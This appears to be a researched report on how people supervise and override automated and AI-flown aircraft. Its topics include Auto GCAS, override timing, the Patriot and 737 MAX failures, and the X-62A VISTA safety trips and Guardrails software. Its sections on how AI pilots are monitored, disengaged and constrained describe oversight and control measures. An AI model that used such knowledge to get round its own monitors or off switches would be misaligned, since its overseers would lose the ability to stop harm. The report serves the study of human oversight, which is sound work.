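The designers worked from three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. Shapiro explains that the first rules out any manoeuvre that would make the aircraft lose control or exceed what the airframe or pilot can stand, and that the second means pilots can fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation without setting the system off.

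When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one takes precedence. According to Griffin and colleagues, the system therefore goes inactive whenever preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. Monitoring software permits a recovery only if the parts supplying the map and the aircraft's position are working properly. The 1998 version also switched to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected alternate flaps. It therefore did not protect a pilot who lost track of the ground on final approach with the landing gear down.

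The engineers ranked preventing crashes last among Auto GCAS's priorities. Fighter pilots can turn the system off, and the engineers had learned from earlier warning systems that pilots do so when a system annoys them. A more protective design might have saved fewer people because more pilots might have turned it off.

### The nuisance budget

To meet the second requirement, engineers had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance activation, meaning unnecessary or too early. Earlier designers had looked for a height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team looked for a time, because 500 feet is enough in a shallow descent but too little in a steep dive.

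Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe the flight tests in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Pilots flew toward terrain at different speeds and angles and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The result was roughly the same across conditions. Pilots accepted a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would just clear the ground. This interval is the "nuisance budget".

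The 1.5-second limit also restricts how large the software's errors can be. Maps, sensors and the simulation of the aircraft all contain errors, so the system has to act a little early to be safe, and the combined margin for these errors has to fit within that limit.

It also rules out a warning that would be effective without annoying pilots. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. The table lists the figures together.

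| Time before the last moment for a hard recovery | What has to happen, or does |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds or more | A warning has to sound if an alert pilot is to recover by hand |
| 1.5 seconds | The earliest point at which pilots accept an automatic recovery |
| 0.8 to 0.25 seconds | The range in which Burns's team designed Auto GCAS to take control |
| 0 | A hard recovery just clears the ground |

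A warning early enough for the pilot to react comes at least half a second too early to be acceptable. Once the automatic recovery begins, the pilot needs more time to intervene than is available, so the team automated the recovery instead of improving the alarm a seventh time.

### What pilots think of it

Two papers report on the same 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that showed when a recovery was coming, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

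Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, asked the pilots how much automation they would accept on a ten-level scale (a different one from McDaniel's). Most were comfortable with level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did, though some said the system would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

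The interviews also revealed a risk that Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons for the same reason. The chevrons give pilots the chance to pull up before the software does, but they also show how close to the ground pilots can go. Pilots who test aircraft during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test aircraft for operational use mostly wanted them on.

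Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that these pilots had helped to develop the system and may have been inclined to like it. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots during the study's first year. They generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They did not think that a pilot's reputation suffered when the system intervened, which matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment might switch it off. But the study also found that the warning cue could change how pilots fly. Interviews can't show how often that happens or whether it has reduced the safety gain.

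### The record so far

According to Shapiro, the system completed 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before it entered service. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real ones, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. But test pilots chose the dives, so they may not have been representative.

By the most recent count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes these figures to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s. The count may be out of date, since EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* already gave the figure of 12 F-16s in its report on three F-22 incidents that became public in 2022.

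Whether an incident counts as a "save" can be a matter of judgement. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three of those incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the company based its number on guidance from a Defense Department safety office.

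In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the F-22's software only sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered by hand. The aircraft was 1,540 feet above the sea and descending at 9,400 feet per minute, which left nearly ten seconds before impact, about five times what an alert pilot needs. A warning can work when the descent is that slow and the pilot is conscious. The F-22 also has a simpler trigger than the F-16, because it uses a preset minimum altitude instead of a terrain map. A preset altitude is adequate over water but would be of little use in a mountain valley.

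A count of saves is not a success rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries nobody needed. Still, each F-16 counted would probably have hit the ground without the system, and other services have found the record convincing. The Marine Corps sought a similar system for its older F/A-18s after seeing the F-16 saves, according to Naval Aviation News (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s.

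### When automatic action should win

The history of mid-air collisions suggests that software should not overrule people simply because they are too slow. These collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and a pilot may have no more time to avoid another fighter than to avoid a hillside. AFRL built an automatic system to prevent them that also acts at the last instant, and combined it with Auto GCAS. AFRL reported that the combined system had done well in flight tests in 2017 but had still not entered service, because no suitable data link existed for the aircraft to share their positions.

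Mid-air collisions are harder to predict than collisions with the ground because another fighter can turn at any moment. The software can predict them well only if both aircraft keep exchanging their positions, so AFRL designed the system around training flights with cooperating aircraft. Pulling up is nearly always the right escape near the ground, but in mid-air it could cause a collision with an aircraft above. The mid-air system therefore chooses among nine manoeuvres and has to coordinate its choice with the other aircraft's. Burns similarly said that heavily loaded transport aircraft may be better off turning away from a mountain than trying to climb over it.

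Accurate prediction matters most, because without it the software will take control when there is no danger or wait until it is too late, and no choice of manoeuvre can make up for that. The second most important condition is a manoeuvre known to be safe, which limits the harm from a mistake. If Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily, the aircraft usually gains altitude and the pilot is annoyed. Slow human reactions are a good reason to use automation, but they don't make it reliable enough to take precedence over a person.

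Auto GCAS can also block a movement of the pilot's hand without going against the pilot's intentions, because no pilot wants to hit the ground. The software never has to assess whether a target is worth the risk. But for most decisions that designers might hand to a fast automatic system, people disagree about what the system should achieve, or change their minds while it runs.

The engineers limited the pilot's override of one predetermined manoeuvre, which lasts a few seconds and which they had tested more than a thousand times, and they still kept the paddle switch. Their decision is a poor precedent for removing the off switch from a system whose designers cannot predict its next action.

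## How quickly can a human supervisor step in?

The F-16's engineers kept the paddle switch, but a switch helps only a pilot who has time to use it. Stopping an automatic system involves four human steps and two delays that the person can't control, and the override prevents the harm only if

**noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + signal delay + stopping < time available**

The left side of the inequality is the intervention time. The signal delay is the time the picture takes to reach the person plus the time the command takes to reach the machine. The stopping time runs from when the command arrives until the system no longer does harm.

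HOTAS shortens the time a pilot takes to move, and it also slightly shortens the time to notice, because a pilot who isn't looking for a switch sees more of what the aircraft is doing. It doesn't change the other four terms.

### Measured response times

A person waiting to press one button when a light comes on typically takes about a quarter of a second. Choosing among several responses takes longer, and each doubling of the number of choices often adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Going from one response to eight therefore adds around half a second. But people in these laboratory tasks know that a signal is coming and what it means, so their reaction times include little of the time needed to notice a signal and understand it.

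Research on automated cars comes closer to real supervision. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used a driving simulator. The participant let the car drive, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, until the car asked for help or a hazard appeared. The simulator then recorded how long the participant took to brake, steer or press a button. The mean time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

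Much of the range in response times reflects how quickly people thought they had to act. In an experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, drivers braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. When Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, the drivers took nearly 20 seconds to respond. When researchers compared short and long time limits directly, drivers with the long limit took 1.35 seconds longer.

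Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily do it well. Zhang and colleagues summarise a review by Radlmayr and Bengler, which concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) notes that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better.

Comparisons within studies give a rough idea of how much time a HOTAS-like arrangement can save. Holding a device such as a phone delayed drivers by 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left their hands free delayed them by 0.29 seconds. The difference suggests that having one's hands full adds about a second to the delay, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

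Other changes reduced response times as much without bringing any control closer. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request to take over, though few studies tested this. They also responded one second faster to the second takeover request in the same experiment, probably because they knew what to look for and what to do.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a smaller analysis of 51 studies, associates head-up displays with 14.8% shorter take-over times, which supports the idea that keeping the eyes up helps with noticing. It associates alerts with a 64.7% reduction, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found. In their analysis, an alert saved 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the overall mean.

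Average times also don't show how slow the drivers most likely to crash may be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individual drivers could be much slower than the means, and that collisions are outliers. In the countdown experiment, for example, a driver one standard deviation slower than average took about 29 seconds. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and the clock stopped when they first responded, although a car braking hard from 130 km/h needs roughly another 4.5 seconds to stop.

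Aircraft designers have to assume a response time before any line pilot has flown the new system. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX allowed far too little time. They assumed that pilots would recognise a certain fault within one second and react within three more, according to *Only 4 seconds to respond?*, ThePrint's news report on the Indonesian investigation of one of the aircraft's crashes.

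Pilots who fly drones from another continent also have to wait for the signal. Travelling at the speed of light, a signal takes 0.24 seconds to go up to a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 km above the equator, and come back down. The pilot therefore sees the trouble a quarter of a second late, and the command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. Video compression, encryption and ground relays add further delay. If the pilot otherwise responded like the average driver, in 2.7 seconds, the total would be at least 3.2 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 metres a second would cover 320 metres. Satellites in low orbit remove most of the half-second signal delay but don't shorten the pilot's own response time.

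### Actions completed before the stop

For a system that acts at a steady rate, the damage a supervisor can't prevent follows from a simple formula:

**actions completed before the stop = actions per second × intervention time**

The table applies it to three speeds. The last row uses the time a Lion Air crew needed to stop a faulty system on a 737 MAX in 2018, a case described below.

| Intervention time | 1 action a second | 10 actions a second | 1,000 actions a second |
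|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (McDaniel's estimate for a pilot already watching the system) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.72 seconds (average driver in the take-over studies) | about 3 | about 27 | 2,720 |
| 4 seconds (assumption for the 737 MAX) | 4 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 220 seconds (Lion Air crew) | 220 | 2,200 | 220,000 |

A supervisor who needs 2.72 seconds can stop the slowest system after about three actions. If a system takes 1,000 actions a second, putting the stop button under the supervisor's finger might save a second and prevent 1,000 actions, but another 1,720 would still go through. The supervisor would have to intervene within a hundredth of a second to let through no more than ten, which is about 25 times faster than people can press a button when a light comes on.

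The formula also gives a maximum speed for the system. If a supervisor needs 2.72 seconds to step in and the organisation can tolerate ten wrong actions, the system should perform no more than 3.7 actions a second.

The number of actions doesn't measure how harmful each one is. A program can write a thousand lines to a log without hurting anyone, while a single missile launch is irreversible. The number that matters is how many actions it takes to cause irreversible harm. If one is enough, a person on the loop has to intervene before that action, however quickly or slowly the system acts.

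### Why watching is slower than flying

A pilot flying by hand pays attention because they must check the result of every stick movement, but a supervisor has no such task to keep them alert. McDaniel cites a review of 45 years of vigilance research, which found that people are unreliable monitors, especially when distracted.

He gives three examples from airliners. An L-1011 crew were busy with a faulty warning-light bulb while the autopilot flew them into a Florida swamp. A 747 crew were dealing with a failing engine over the Pacific when the aircraft, still on autopilot, rolled out of control and fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. A DC-10 ran off the end of a runway in New York after its automatic throttle failed and nobody noticed the excessive speed. Each aircraft had a crew of three, so one person could have kept watching while the others dealt with the problem, but extra supervisors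 add little protection if they all look at the same thing.

Even a supervisor who notices the trouble may not know what led up to it. A pilot at the controls knows the aircraft's speed, height and recent movements, while a supervisor may have to look them up. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task. Drivers who were required to watch the road took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over, compared with 2.80 seconds for drivers who weren't. The second comparison is weaker because the studies differed in other ways.

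Trust can slow people down as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow the system when it is wrong. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and reported missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He knew the driver was supposed to supervise the car, but people have little reason to keep checking a system that has performed well for hours.

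Supervisors also lose practice. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite a stall warning. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. One crash can't show how much skill pilots had lost, particularly since the crew also faced many confusing alerts. But the problem is hard to avoid, because people get less practice at taking over as automation becomes more reliable.

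Requiring approval for every action doesn't solve these problems if the requests arrive too quickly. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people working at "machine speed" will bundle decisions together or accept recommendations without proper checks. They quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender and added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". Another user said 36,000 more targets were waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 200 hours without a break to check them. Hill and Gerras rely on a few reported quotations rather than measurements, but the arithmetic supports their worry that people will formally approve recommendations without properly checking them, which in effect leaves the decisions to the system.

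### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) recounts the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado and its two crew members. The other aircraft was a US Navy fighter, whose pilot died. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

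Patriot is a ground-based system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. According to Kahn and colleagues, it can identify and engage a target by itself in automatic mode, while a person watches and can halt the engagement. This places the operator on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but a person has to order the launch, which places the operator in the loop.

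Patriot operators had very little time in both modes. The Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, and it warned in its 2002 guidance that there was very little time to decide about such targets. Patriot also had to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At twice the speed of sound, such a missile would cover 20 km in about half a minute, so an operator who waited to be sure might lose the battery and its crew.

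The system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators' screen displayed the computer's conclusions as icons, and a coded radio exchange was supposed to identify friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that this identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

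The operators had few other ways to check an icon. The board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other air-defence systems and sometimes to its own battalion headquarters. A few extra seconds would have been of limited use to an operator with no second source of information.

Training made operators less likely to question the system at all. The board concluded that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues add that the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and that Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged trust. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and the operator could have prevented the launch simply by withholding approval, but confirmed it against a wrongly identified target.

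An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that for 12 years the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

The procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Of the 11 targets that the board's summary describes Patriot engaging, two were friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needed to know that proportion, rather than the much lower rate of mistaken shootdowns per sortie, which was about one in 20,000.

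The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That would have suited the Iraq war, but more human control helps only if an attack leaves time for it, and the board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation.

Distrusting the system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a military aircraft that was descending. The Navy had trained its crews to rely on their own judgement, and this crew was under extreme stress because it was fighting Iranian ships at the same time.

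### The 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that could stop the faulty system, and pilots had minutes to use it. Two crews still lost control, and 346 people died.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a false reading from either could activate MCAS.

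Pilots had two ways to override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel reversed its movement of the stabilizer, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, which stayed off until a pilot switched it back on.

The first crew to face the fault survived it on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop it, ThePrint reports. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), which investigated the crashes for the US Congress, credits a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and gave the other two instructions that enabled them to regain control. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor, turned it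 back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good, but he did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. When MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the switches on the wheel until the stabilizer had been moving for ten seconds. MCAS then acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time with the wheel switches, but at the end they did not counter it fully. They never used the cutout, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

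The captain's first movement was faster than Boeing had assumed, but the crew didn't understand what they were counteracting. The false sensor reading had also set off a vibrating stall warning and messages about conflicting speeds and altitudes, each of which pointed to a different procedure. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

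After that crash, US regulators told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX apparently used the switches. But MCAS had already left the stabilizer in a nose-down position, and the cutout disabled the motor that could have moved it back. The crew found that trimming by hand didn't work, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact the flight recorder registered brief electric commands to the stabilizer, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

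The Ethiopian crew's override worked, but it did not leave the aircraft in the safe state that McDaniel's Rule 15 requires. Pressing the switch stopped MCAS from making things worse, but to undo what MCAS had already done, the crew needed the motor they had just switched off.

Boeing had tested how pilots would respond, but under easier conditions. In a flight simulator, its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched pilots deal with it. They did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots faced none of the other alerts. Even so, according to the House committee, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation and called the condition "catastrophic".

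Six extra seconds matter because the stabilizer keeps moving until the pilot responds. MCAS could move it by up to 2.5 degrees in about 10 seconds. At a steady rate, it would have moved about one degree after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten.

The assumed response time also influenced the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing's belief that pilots would respond within four seconds helped it classify an MCAS failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". With that rating, Boeing did not have to do a more extensive analysis of how the system could fail. The optimistic estimate of pilots' response time therefore made it easier to approve a system that depended on one sensor at a time.

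### Who gets the blame

When an override fails, investigators ask why the person didn't use it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns that the answer is often unfair. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

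An override can make it easier for a system's maker to blame the supervisor for not stopping it. Pilots of the 737 MAX were meant to protect against an MCAS failure, but most did not know that MCAS existed. British courts and prosecutors also blamed people for the errors of a much slower system. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty Post Office accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The Post Office chose to believe that hundreds of them were thieves rather than accept that the software was wrong.

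The best reply to Elish is that operators don't always get the blame and sometimes deserve a share of it. Kahn and colleagues note that after accidents with automated cars, people often blame the software and overlook how the driver misused it. The official reviews of Patriot and the 737 MAX also went well beyond the operators. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's identification system, communications and training. The NTSB criticised the assumptions behind the MAX's certification, and its officials stressed that their report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Operators who never bore any responsibility would also have less reason to stay alert.

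Comparing the time needed to intervene with the time available helps show whether the operator is to blame. If even an attentive, well-trained person could not have acted in time, blaming the operator makes no sense, and responsibility lies with whoever relied on them as a safeguard. If the operator had enough time but chose to do something else, they deserve some of the blame. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

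Even then the designer may share responsibility, because boredom and over-trust are predictable. US road-safety regulators later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A manufacturer that counts on a human backup should therefore have to show that ordinary users can act in time under realistic conditions. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB similarly asked that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly be required to account for every alert that might sound at the same time.

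## How do pilots command and override aircraft flown by AI?

The US Air Force has tested two arrangements for supervising an aircraft flown by AI. In the X-62A VISTA, an experimental F-16, a safety pilot sits in the aircraft and can override the AI by taking over the flying. With Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, a fighter pilot in another aircraft sends orders over a data link. To override the AI, the pilot sends a new order, which works only if the link transmits it and the drone's software carries it out.

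### A safety pilot in the cockpit

VISTA began in the 1990s as an F-16 that engineers could program to handle like other aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a test pilot could learn how a transport or business jet feels from the fighter's cockpit. Upgrades in 2022 gave the aircraft enough computing power for machine-learning models, and AI agents first flew it that December. The Air Force ran the tests with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

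The aircraft has two protections against a bad decision by the AI. A safety pilot can switch the AI off and fly by hand, and a system of "safety trips" automatically disconnects the experimental AI software and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft reaches a limit. The Air Current reports that engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, that it monitors more than 200 limits, and that the 2022 upgrades left it unchanged. One of these limits is on how hard the aircraft can pull.

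The safety trips respond to what the aircraft is doing, regardless of how the AI chose its commands. Engineers can therefore try a new version of the AI without first proving that it will behave well in every situation. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update its AI agents with data from one flight and fly them again within hours.

In 2023 the AI fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

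These results are better evidence about the AI than about the override, because nobody had to use the override. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course would close the last 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds. McDaniel estimated that an attentive pilot needs about one second to intervene, which would leave almost no time to turn away. At the closest point, safety depended mostly on earlier precautions, such as the gradual build-up, and on the human pilot in the other F-16.

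Twenty-one flights are also too few to show that disengagements would be rare. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, an AI that needed to be switched off on one flight in eight would have about a 6% chance of completing all 21 without being switched off. Because the software changed so much, the later flights also did not test the same AI as the earlier ones.

Pilots who dislike what the AI does can also suggest changes without switching it off. Shield AI, which developed some of the agents, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. On early flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers added that limit to its training. The company says this immediately made the attacks more precise and safer. Such a correction comes too late for the attack that prompted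 it but applies to all later ones.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the VISTA aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. His flight showed that the service's leaders trusted the aircraft and its safeguards, but one more flight adds very little evidence about how often the AI makes mistakes.

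### Taking control gradually

A safety trip takes all control from the AI at once, which ends the manoeuvre and often the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method that they tried on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, called Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the command for a safe backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

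**command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command**

The software keeps predicting how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began the backup turn now. The number λ depends on that margin. It is 1 when no margin is left, which gives the backup turn full control, and it shrinks toward 0 as the margin grows. If engineers set λ to one half at a margin of 100 feet, it would be a quarter at 200 feet and an eighth at 300. If the pilot asked for 4 G at the 100-foot margin and the backup turn needed 2 G, the aircraft would pull 3 G.

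Auto GCAS also predicts an escape path, but it intervenes only at the last moment. Guardrails starts earlier and takes only as much control as necessary, so a pilot can fly along a limit for some time without a sudden intervention.

The team tested the software against pilots who tried to break the limits. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. Guardrails held the limits in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights, apart from brief overshoots of a fraction of a G when the pull was limited to 4 G. These happened because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command.

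Those overshoots matter because the method's mathematical proof of safety assumes that the aircraft behaves like the model in the software. That model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes the pull never overshoots. Overshooting by a fraction of a G did no harm at 4 G, but a similar error in altitude would be serious close to the ground.

A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. The same software can supervise an AI, since all it needs from the AI is the command it has given. But an AI may find combinations of commands that no test pilot thought to try.

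Tests on the X-62A have since moved closer to combat. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of software that dodges missiles and a plan to give the aircraft a combat radar. Test pilots still fly aboard so they can disengage the AI.

### Disengagement as a measure of distrust

Researchers can gauge a pilot's distrust of an AI by counting how often the pilot switches it off. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots each managed a mission in nine live-flight dogfight scenarios while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, used eye tracking to see how much they checked on it, and measured their mental workload. They compared these with conventional trust ratings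 and concluded that the measures could indicate trust during flight.

The study does not establish whether the pilots trusted the agent the right amount, a question the researchers left to future work. A pilot who never disengages the agent may have judged correctly that it is flying well, or may have stopped monitoring it. Eye tracking helps distinguish these cases, but to measure excessive trust directly, experimenters would have to make the agent fail on purpose and see which pilots intervene.

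In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell tested an aid that manages the pilot's attention. The pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI appeared to control the aircraft. With the aid, they performed those tasks better, trusted the AI more and had a lower workload. The lower workload leaves a pilot more attention for noticing trouble, but the higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

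### A pilot in another aircraft

A pilot on the ground can still have a control stick. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes Canadian tests of an aircraft that could fly itself from gate to gate, with either a safety pilot aboard or a remote pilot at a ground station. The remote pilot had flight controls and could take over by hand.

Tyler Gavin, an engineer on Anduril's Fury, one of the Air Force's two new drones, said the company had deliberately skipped the usual approach of putting a stick and throttle in a box on the ground (Aerospace America, *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, 2026). Operators instead tell CCAs what they want done. One person can then direct several of them, which would be impossible if each had to be flown by hand.

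Seck (2026) reports in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* that in June the Air Force chose both competing designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, for production, and that it ultimately wants 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The F-22 will be the first fighter to command them.

The first of three F-22 demonstrations, on 21 October 2025, used an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the F-22 pilot directed the drone through a mock mission over Nevada, using a tablet and new radios in both aircraft. The companies mainly wanted to know whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*.

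In February 2026, General Atomics announced a second flight that tested more commands. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the pilot told the drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, patrol an area and engage simulated threats. The pilot used Bashi, a cockpit interface made by the software company Autonodyne.

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the YFQ-44A drone, in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force as saying the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone. The drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A month later, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate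 air combat maneuvers*, reported that CCAs had flown in formation and practised air combat beyond visual range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software.

In all three demonstrations, the pilot chose the task and software determined how the drone flew it. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes two kinds of software that divide this work. "Mission autonomy", which one Air Force commander called "essentially the pilot in the seat", carries out complex tasks from basic directions. "Flight autonomy" handles basic flying and keeps the aircraft safe.

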